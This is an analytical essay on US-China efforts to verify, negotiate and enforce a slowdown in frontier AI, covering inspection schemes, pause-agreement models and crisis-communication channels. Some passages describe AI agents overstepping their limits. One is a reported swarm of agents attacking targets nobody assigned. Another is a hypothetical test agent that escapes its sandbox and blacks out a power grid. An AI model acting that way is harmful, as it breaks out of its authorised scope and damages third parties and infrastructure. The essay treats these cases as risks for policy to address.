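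AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments could accept the exposure of their companies' secrets. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read messages, code, work logs and records of chip use, but not change them. Companies already keep most of these records, so inspections could start without new technology. In response to worries about trade secrets, the article argues that states can already get them by hacking, bribing staff or waiting for researchers to change jobs.

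That answer is only partly convincing. IFP also thinks that AI companies cannot keep well-resourced states from stealing their model weights. But a spy who occasionally gets in learns less than an inspector who can search a company's files every day, and a government cannot expel the inspector without appearing to break the agreement. Whole-lab inspection also would not reach a laboratory that a government has kept secret, so inspectors would still need to account for the chips.

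Researchers hope to avoid the trade-off by limiting what an inspection reveals. IFP describes an AI inspector that would examine secret files, report only whether the other side had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. But both governments would have to trust the same AI, and neither has much reason to trust one that the other built.

Inspectors can already check that chips are turned off without learning many secrets, because they can confirm that a rack has no power without reading any code. Verifying a complete halt would therefore expose less than verifying a rule that allowed ordinary AI services but banned automated research. IFP warns that without better technology, "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it. For now, governments would have to give up either some of their secrets or a lot of useful computing.

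### Lessons from nuclear inspection

American and Soviet negotiators faced the same trade-off, and at first they limited only what they could count from a distance. The SALT I agreements of 1972 capped missile launchers rather than warheads, because satellites could photograph only the launchers. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Scher notes that treaties up to New START, signed in 2010, kept this protection. An AI agreement could similarly limit large data centres and forbid governments from disguising them.

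In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many on-site inspections a ban on underground nuclear tests would need, so they banned tests everywhere else. In 1988, in the Joint Verification Experiment, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, so they tried out the instruments together before relying on them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) credits this experiment with helping arms control. In 1990 the two countries ratified a limit on underground tests that they had signed in 1974.

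New START inspectors counted the warheads on missiles, but the host country could cover the warheads to hide their design. AI researchers want a similar check that confirms one fact and conceals the rest. The inspections still depended on politics. They stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Inspection rights can also go unused, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where no member has ever exercised its right to demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory.

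*If you can't trust then verify*, a post on LessWrong, compares AI chips with the fissile material in nuclear weapons, because both are scarce and the danger largely depends on them. The comparison works well for chips but badly for software. A fixed stock of plutonium limits how many bombs a country can make, but a fixed stock of chips can do more each year as algorithms improve. A country could also copy a finished model, which it can't do with a warhead.

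A small violation might also matter more. When each superpower had thousands of warheads, ten hidden ones would have changed little. If an intelligence explosion is possible, one hidden project could outweigh everything the inspectors had counted.

Biological weapons may be a better comparison, because their laboratories can be small and much of the equipment has civilian uses. The 1972 treaty that banned them had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while running an enormous secret programme. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from scientists who defected, starting in 1989. A ban on AI research could fail in the same way if it had no verification, and insiders might again be the best source of evidence.

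### The July 2026 letter and what followed

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, staff at the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It later had 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026), including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

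The letter argued that companies and countries might need to buy time, that competition discouraged any of them from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together did not exist. It did not call for an immediate slowdown. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter.

The signatories were in a good position to know how close their companies were to automating AI research. But as IFP pointed out in August, the letter gave no detailed evidence for its claims and did not define pacing. IFP still thought the risk was serious enough to prepare for. It reported that, even by optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical verification, and that no organisation was responsible for getting the tools ready.

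IFP proposed a consortium of government and industry to lend researchers hardware, since a single rack of advanced chips can cost more than $3 million. The consortium would also build a demonstration data centre and hold contests in which teams would try to cheat on mock agreements without getting caught. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would run a programme modelled on Project Vela, which developed ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests. The proposals did not come with funding.

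Some practical tests were already under way. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the engineering firm's own pilot, which uses network taps and repeated calculations to check the work of a rack of Nvidia H200s. It also describes a testbed run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks safeguards on H100 servers and publishes the results, including failures. The two firms wrote this account of their own work. Lucid's test is the more informative one, because rivals would need safeguards that withstand attack. Both projects are far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

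The safety audits that American companies accepted in the autumn are not a substitute for verification between governments, because Beijing has little reason to rely on auditors whom those companies hire. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly argues that Amodei's September proposal to place independent evaluators inside companies would not let either government know whether the other was complying. She thinks perfect verification is impossible, and that an agreement should make cheating risky and burdensome enough that complying is the better choice.

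By that standard, Washington and Beijing could begin before secure chips are ready. They could record new chips as they leave the factory and repeat the approach of 1988 by testing each other's inspection methods on a small cluster that holds no secrets.

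## Agreements to pause or slow AI, and how long they could hold

Before inspectors can check a limit on AI, governments have to agree what the limit is, who must keep to it, what happens to a country that breaks it and when it ends. The strictest detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit best known for its scenario AI 2027, published "Plan A", a year-by-year story in *AI 2040* of what the group thinks governments should do. Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) followed in September. It is an outline rather than a draft treaty, and only its last step is global.

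| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | Amodei's global step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and China, then nearly every other country | The United States and China, with other countries as observers | Democracies, then authoritarian governments if possible |
| Limit | Size of training runs, and research towards superintelligence | Capability, under a ceiling that both countries raise together | Pace of progress, with no figure in the outline |
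| Response to violations | Sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the project | Destruction of the violator's data centres | None in the outline |
| End | When people can build superintelligence safely, perhaps in decades | Deal in 2029, pause in 2035, restart in 2040 | None in the outline |

### How the limits would work

MIRI's draft would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could train another model on that scale, although companies could keep using the models they already had.

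The draft agreement bans anyone from keeping more computing power outside a monitored site than 16 H100 chips provide. Those chips were worth about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their top speed, they would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. Because better algorithms would weaken these limits, the draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify.

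Scher and colleagues want nearly every country to join because they expect a pause by fewer countries to gain little time. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Plan A allows much more AI. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries would declare their computing power and stop all new training while they negotiated. Training would then resume, but companies would have to publish their algorithms. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments would together raise the limit on AI capabilities until AI matched the best human experts. They would then pause and use those systems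 to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

The 2040 restart date is based partly on a guess about how long any deal can last. Alexander points out that New START has expired and that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The planners also expect inspectors to miss about 1.5% of existing chips. A cheating government might use those chips to gain a decisive advantage in a little over a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous training might eventually need no more hardware than a university owns.

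Amodei wants companies to slow down without halting training, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because, in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He thinks even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the danger if researchers used them well.

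An agreement to slow AI needs a way to measure the pace of development. Dean and Larsen, who helped write Plan A, suggest one in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Companies would report how they used their chips, and a slowdown would cut the share used to make models more capable, from 66% to 20% in their example. They admit that companies could cheat on simple reports, but think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%.

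### What a leader risks by slowing down alone

The economist Li Gan built a model to test Plan A and similar agreements. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a leading country and a follower advance along a scale of AI capability from 0, where AI can do the engineering work of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1. It covers the second half of the scale in the last three months because better AI speeds up research.

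The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap between the two. At the start it accounts for 81% of the follower's progress, but its contribution shrinks as the gap narrows because there is less left to copy.

A halted leader therefore stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. In a simplified version, let *u* be the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader halts. Then

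catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*.

If *u* is 4, the result is about 2, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. With no diffusion, the follower would need only six months.

On these numbers, the leader could pause alone for up to a year. If it spent 12 months on safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe would fall from 80% to 29%, close to the 27% if both countries paused. But this assumes that whichever country finishes first also ends the danger from the other's AI, for example by stopping the other project. A 24-month pause by both countries reduces the risk to 7% under that assumption, but only to 79% without it.

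The leader could also slow down and keep its lead. At equal capability, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed, so the leader would stay ahead even if it cut the share of its compute used to make AI more capable from the usual 50% to 0.86%.

However, a slowdown is not necessarily safe even if the leader stays ahead. A cap on the leader's monthly risk would raise the global risk from 80% to 97%, because it would slow the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous and the follower could catch up. If the leader instead spread the delay over the whole period, always putting 5% of its compute into capability and 25% into safety, the global risk would fall to 41%. Amodei's earlier steps would bind only companies in democracies, so how those companies slowed down would matter as well as for how long.

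### Why growing compute shortens an agreement

If both countries pause, the gap in capability stays the same. But they keep building data centres to serve their customers, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that broke the agreement in the second year would have far more compute than one that broke it in the first month, so it would overtake the halted leader sooner. The response window, the time the leader has to discover a breakout and restart, therefore shrinks even while both countries comply.

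Whether the agreement survives depends on how much a country expects to gain by cheating. In Gan's main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks the agreement gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond. If the rival discovers the breach in time, it resumes racing too, and both get 1.0. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches about 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

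Giving inspectors a 32% chance of discovery costs little if they have 12 months and much more if they have six, because they then have to work twice as intensively. Each country gains only 1.5 from cooperation, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
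| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

The two governments could postpone that date by also committing to the same safety research, which would make cooperation safer and more valuable. In Gan's illustration, the agreement would then hold until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8. By then, the time left in Gan's 36-month pause is shorter than a breakout would take, so the model no longer applies. But if the leader needed two months to restart, the agreement would hold only until month 10.9, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin.

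A 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan does. A government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. Even at the start of the pause, reducing that to 10% would require each country to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Leaders who doubted their rival's judgement might find it hard to accept an agreement that offered only a 32% chance of discovery.

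### How much the dates depend on assumptions

Gan took the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the 18-month sprint from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters had estimated them by judgement. He chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost himself, and says that no evidence shows how much governments value survival compared with control. He also assumed that the follower always takes 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader.

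The dates depend heavily on the assumed risks. The main example uses milder risks than the rest of the model. When Gan uses the model's own risks, including an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to restart is not credible. With a lower estimate of the danger, cooperation is worth less and the agreement lasts about three days.

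In the model, being overtaken by the follower also counts as a strategic defeat. Yet a leader that waited the full 36 months would still finish first, at month 39.6, because the follower, once ahead, has nobody left to copy. The shrinking window therefore matters most if a country could use a temporary lead, perhaps to disable its rival's networks.

The agreement is harder to maintain when the follower has as much compute as the leader. A follower six months behind would then catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The agreement could never start at the original cost, but it could at half that cost.

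If the countries were also equal in capability, any secret advance would immediately put the cheating country ahead, so an agreement would work only if a small lead were not decisive. The agreement would hold until month 12.4 if a decisive lead were worth 12 months of full-speed progress, but it would never hold if six months were enough.

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, longer than any of these. But Plan A expects compute to grow by between about 25% and 100% a year during the pause, whereas Gan assumes it quadruples every year. If compute doubled every 18 months, Gan's formula for equal rivals and a 12-month decisive lead would give about 31 months. Halving the cost of monitoring as well would raise that to about 69 months, enough for the whole pause. Slowing the growth of compute is therefore at least as important to Plan A as better inspection.

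*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, warns that the later the deal collapsed, the faster an intelligence explosion could be. Forethought calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On these figures, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

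Forethought leans towards the reverse of Plan A, at least at first, which would mean halting the construction of data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. In Gan's model this would stop the response window from shrinking. The drawbacks are that algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that people may find it harder to follow the reasoning of AI that gets its ability from new software. But governments could build more data centres later if the approach failed, whereas they would struggle to tear down ones that companies were already using.

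### Punishing a country that cheats

The United States and China could together put great pressure on any third country that broke an agreement. MIRI's draft relies on this pressure, starting with sanctions and using sabotage as a last resort. But no higher authority could enforce the agreement against either of them, so each would have to punish the other's violations itself.

In Gan's model, the only punishment is to resume the race. Plan A goes much further, with "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would put its data centres within the other's reach, American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also stop unless the other government kept sending them permission to run. If either country caught the other cheating, it could cut off the other's chips and destroy its data centres.

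Forethought doubts that China would enforce the agreement by destroying American data centres. The United States would destroy Chinese data centres in return, and fear of this would deter China, just as fear of retaliation keeps the peace between nuclear powers. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, or the United States could quickly rebuild, so both countries could lose most of their physical economies.

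China would also come out of the exchange weaker relative to the United States. In Plan A, China has 20% of the world's compute by 2040 and the United States has 35%. Both also keep some chips in storage, safe from attack, in roughly the proportions that existed before the deal, when China had 8% and the United States 80%. With only the stored chips left, China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to about a tenth. Its leaders might prefer to race, and if an intelligence explosion took only days, they could lose by taking a couple of days to decide.

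Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies before anyone checked it. Smaller penalties that a government could impose immediately, such as cutting off some of a violator's chips for a month, would be easier to believe, and mistakes would be easier to undo. But they might not deter a country that thought it was about to win everything.

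Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that better monitoring can help show whether a country has broken its promise, but cannot give either government a reason to keep accepting the deal as leaders and relative power change. This is the commitment problem that can also lead to preventive war. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* finds the same weakness in the planners' own list of ways the deal could fail. In most of those scenarios, the monitoring works, but officials explain away the warnings or a leader decides to go ahead anyway.

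### Why China would refuse second place

A pause that holds everyone at their current level of AI development keeps the leader ahead. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) describes a meeting in Beijing where an American visitor mentioned the nuclear cooperation that Washington and Moscow built up after the Cuban missile crisis, and a Chinese participant replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

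Amodei promises that a coordinated slowdown would preserve the American lead. That helps win support in Washington but is a reason for Beijing to refuse. Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much an unequal split could shorten an agreement. In his main example, each country expects half of the control that AI will bring, and the agreement holds until month 18.9. If the leader expects 55%, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement holds only until month 10.8. At 60%, it lasts less than three months.

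Plan A offers China something closer to a tie, which Alexander thinks it would accept because it is losing the race. Forethought worries that if the deal broke down, China could go on to dominate, because by then it would have nearly caught up in compute and would know all the published algorithms.

These findings suggest that an agreement lasts longer when the rewards are shared equally but ends sooner when the parties are equally capable. Negotiators could try giving China generous access to AI services and a share of the profits while leaving it somewhat behind in compute. Chinese leaders may not accept that exchange, since the services, unlike their own compute, would depend on American goodwill.

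In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), published in October, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not agree to a deal that makes it permanently second, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The threat is meant to make the alternative to a deal worse for China. The obvious target is trade in chips, because chip shortages are the biggest threat to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, according to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*.

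Throttling could also give the United States a little protection if China refused. In Gan's model, cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. Halving diffusion, for instance through better security at AI companies, lengthens it to 14.9 months.

The threat has to be believable, and recent American policy makes that difficult. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) recounts how the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of AI chips to China in August 2025 in exchange for 15% of the revenue. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still described Washington as torn between making deals with China and enforcing strict controls, though Rhodium considered a middle path more likely than either. Beijing might reasonably expect to wait out an American threat because Washington keeps selling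 exceptions to it.

China can also retaliate. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that China controls about 70% of the world's supply of rare earths and restricted exports of them during the trade dispute, while Chinese exporters got around American tariffs by rerouting their supply chains. Advanced chips are harder to replace than most goods, which favours a threat limited to chips over a general trade war. Such a war would also be expensive for the United States. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, estimates that breaking with the Chinese economy would cost more than $1 trillion in lost American sales over ten years.

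As with threats of sabotage, giving in has to leave China better off, so the United States would have to offer relief from its existing controls. But relief would give China more chips and so shorten the United States' response window. American negotiators could release chips gradually and only to monitored sites, which would let them stop if China cheated.

Shortly before Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI in September, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks was possible.

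### What a pause would cost, and who would control it

Slowing AI could delay medical advances. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. MIRI's researchers accept that their draft agreement would mean giving up useful AI, imposing costs on industry and ending the American lead. They consider this worthwhile because they find even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable.

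The size of the loss depends on how capable AI is allowed to become before it is stopped. MIRI would stop it roughly where it is, or somewhat below. Plan A would stop it only after AI could match the best human scientists, and Alexander expects those systems to cure diseases and produce double-digit or even triple-digit economic growth during the pause. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports a forecast that only 8% of Americans would still have paid work by the mid-2030s. If the forecast is even roughly right, Plan A would keep most of AI's economic benefits but do little to spare society the disruption.

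Critics also fear that enforcement would require a surveillance state. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that Plan A's rules apply to chip factories, their customers and data centres, which would have to register and accept inspections. He compares this to how governments already regulate products such as eggs and milk. The comparison is fair for a company with 10,000 chips, but it fits MIRI's draft less well, since a small business or a university department could own 16 chips and a ban on research would limit what scientists may work on. Both plans would become more intrusive if better algorithms made smaller computers dangerous.

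The countries and companies that lead in AI might use an agreement to keep their lead. MIRI's draft starts with an executive council of two governments, because a small group can change the rules quickly, but India or Brazil might ask why two governments should decide when everyone else may build advanced AI. In Plan A, other countries accept the rules without much of a vote, in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, which responds to an earlier essay by Amodei, argues that a system that leaves out much of the world will struggle to verify compliance with its rules and to be seen as legitimate.

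Plan A does less to protect leading companies, because they would have to publish their algorithms and dozens of others could catch up. Its weak point is how to decide on changes to the limit. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan has no decision procedures. If raising the limit required both governments' consent, either could keep it low for as long as that suited its own industry.

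A fixed expiry date would guard against this, since both governments would have to agree again to keep the limits. But each would also know when the other would be free to race, which would give both a strong reason to stockpile chips beforehand.

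## Shared norms, dialogue and crisis channels

The United States and China are a long way from agreeing on AI limits that inspectors can check. In the meantime, they can agree on norms, which are expectations of conduct that no inspector enforces, such as warning other countries before testing a long-range missile.

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and some collided. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, captains had to signal what they were about to do and could not practise attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. The two navies met every year to go through complaints, though no inspectors sailed with the fleets. Dangerous encounters became rarer, but the naval arms race carried on.

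The agreement helped by defining what counted as provocation. Before 1972, a captain who saw another ship aim its guns at his could not tell routine harassment from the start of an attack. Once most captains had stopped aiming guns at other ships, there were fewer false alarms, and a captain who still did it was sending a much clearer warning.

Norms also discourage bad conduct, because a government that breaks a public promise gives its rival a grievance that other countries will recognise, and its own officials may object. Negotiators who later want a stronger agreement can start from wording that both leaders have already accepted.

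A norm is most likely to last when each side prefers to keep it as long as the other does, as in a trust dilemma. It is much weaker if either side would gain by cheating. In 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama promised that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye found fewer Chinese break-ins the following year, although the decline had begun before the promise. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

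### What the two governments have agreed

The clearest norm on AI dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Accounts of the three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026 are less consistent.

| Meeting | American version | Chinese version |
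|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A "constructive relationship of strategic stability" | The same phrase, which for Beijing includes respect for its "core interests" |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", meeting next "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", meeting next "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents" |
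| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should "always be involved" in military decisions, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Xi's call to keep AI under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

The phrase from Beijing shows how leaders can build on an agreed text. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official Chinese list from September, puts the phrase first and adds the words "on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity". In November the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship it describes. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, had presented the AI dialogue in September as part of building that relationship.

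ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the Washington agreement, which differ mainly in what they call the technology. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports a White House announcement that the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference matters little as long as both sides understand that the channel covers every kind of AI. Otherwise, an official who took the American name in its older sense might not report an accident involving an ordinary model.

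According to the Chinese list, the two armed forces would also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The accounts of Shenzhen are the hardest to reconcile. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview Bessent gave CNBC the day after the meeting. He first said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", but later spoke only of "major" military operations. A drone that chose its own target in a small raid would break the broader rule but perhaps not the narrower one. Either rule would cover far more than the 2024 nuclear statement but might require less, because an officer who spends ten seconds approving a machine's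 recommendation is involved but has little control.

Beijing's published account does not confirm either version. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's "safety risks" and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but Xinhua does not list this as agreed. A longer version published by Guangming Online under the same title (2026) has "security risks" instead. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. English speakers tend to use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks, a distinction that officials would have to make in a crisis.

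BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails". BigGo is a news aggregator, and the phrase appears in neither Xinhua's account nor the report of Bessent's interview, so its report is weak evidence of a deal. Trump's opposition to international rules is better established. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation.

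### Whether the dialogue took place

American and Chinese officials first discussed AI in September as part of their trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The session due by November was therefore a follow-up. On 8 October a reporter asked when it would happen and whether senior officials would attend, and Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, told the reporter to ask the department in charge.

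On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but nothing to announce, and called the matter "a work in progress" (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). Bessent said the same day that the two countries were still setting up the dialogue (Shi and Liu, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, 2026). He expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance it.

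Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's interview afterwards mentions a session of the dialogue, and there was no public sign of one by early December. The two sides may have met in private, or the governments could count the leaders' conversation about AI as the promised "exchange", since neither text defines the word. But a working dialogue would normally have a date, a list of participants and an agenda, and neither government has published any of these. An earlier AI dialogue, under Biden, met only once, in Geneva in May 2024.

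Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### An accident that looks like an attack

The incident channel is the most practical of these steps. Suppose a Chinese company is testing how well an AI agent finds flaws in software. A configuration error gives the agent internet access, as happened in Anthropic's tests. It is 2 a.m. in Beijing and early afternoon in Washington. The agent breaks into an American power company, and two hours later 400,000 homes have no electricity.

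American analysts trace the traffic to Chinese servers. They know that Chinese state hackers have hidden in American infrastructure before, apparently to be able to disrupt it in a war, so an attack seems at least as likely as an accident.

A simple denial from Beijing would achieve little, because Beijing would also deny a real attack. To be convincing, the message has to include information an attacker would want to keep secret, such as the network addresses the agent is using, the passwords it has stolen and the flaw it exploited. American engineers could use this information to stop the agent, so sending it would ruin a real attack.

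Suppose Washington initially thinks there is a 50% chance of an attack. It expects Beijing to send these details after 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. The chance of an attack then falls to about 11% if the details arrive and rises to about 82% if they don't.

The second figure shows how a channel could make matters worse. Once Washington expects a warning, silence looks like guilt, but Beijing may be silent because it doesn't know what has happened. The company's engineers may be asleep or hoping to fix the problem before anyone notices. A government can't pass on a warning until the company reports to it, so both countries would need to make companies report serious incidents within about an hour and have somebody on duty all night. Either government should also be able to send a message that it is investigating, and Washington should ask Beijing before drawing conclusions.

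| Time after discovery | What Beijing would need to send | What Washington could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Whose agent it is, and that the government did not order an attack | Delay retaliation and start checking |
| 3 hours | Network addresses, stolen passwords and the flaw it used | Find the agent and block it |
| 12 hours | Whether the company has stopped every copy | Decide whether the emergency is over |
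| 2 weeks | Records of the test and the cause of the failure | Check the earlier messages against the evidence |

These times are only a guess at what would be fast enough. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and the two governments set up a hotline the following year. It was a teleprinter, not the "red telephone" to which some people have likened the AI channel, because written messages are harder to misunderstand. Writing would matter even more for an AI channel, since reading out a thousand network addresses over the phone is impractical.

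Officials have settled few of these details in public. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports.

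Chinese negotiators seem to be asking the right questions. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described their plans in *What Will the November China-US AI Dialogue Discuss?* The account expected the two sides to discuss what counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents a government must report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if it fails to report one.

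A government might still prefer to keep quiet. Suppose getting caught hiding an accident would hurt it five times as much as the embarrassment and exposed secrets that come with reporting one. It should then report only if the chance of getting caught is above 20%. It would use the channel to report a blackout, but not a near miss that no foreigner had noticed. Yuyuan Tantian points out that without reports there is no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. Near misses would probably make up most of that record.

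### Whether steps like these matter

Sceptics can point to other events around the Shenzhen meeting. Three days before it, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, including those on foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The day after the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Neither government has accepted any limit on how fast it develops AI, and neither would face a penalty for ignoring the channel.

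The record of using such channels is also poor. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and Beijing refused, although the two armed forces had been connected by a telephone link since 2008.

Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du defend narrow cooperation in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026). They accept that the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma over the pace of AI development, but argue that the United States can gain from cooperating on safety without sharing its best models, slowing its own development or trusting China. Both countries want to contain an AI cyber incident before it spreads through shared software and supply chains. Zhang and Du acknowledge that a company that reports a failure bears the burden of doing so and may show attackers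 where it is vulnerable.

The sceptics are right about the race, so we should expect less of the channel, but it is still worth having. In the blackout example, an hour's warning would be valuable even if both countries were building AGI as fast as they could. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a similar judgement from analysts, who saw no major breakthrough in the September summit but thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

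### Which risks norms can reduce

Norms are most useful for preventing mistakes that both governments want to avoid, above all retaliation for an accident. They can also discourage either side from letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Neither government has much reason to allow this while its leaders expect to have time to decide, but one that feared losing its missiles within minutes might change its mind. Its rival might never find out, because no outsider can inspect the software in a command bunker.

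The effect on loss of control is likely to be smaller. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Better tests could prevent some accidents, and neither side would have to reveal how it trains its models. But exchanging testing practices does not oblige a company to delay a model that fails a test.

Norms can do little about a secret breakout, or about the fear that a rival will soon be too strong to resist. Washington and Beijing could at least widen the crisis channel to cover suspicious projects as well as accidents, so that Beijing could ask about an American company's sudden secrecy before considering sabotage.

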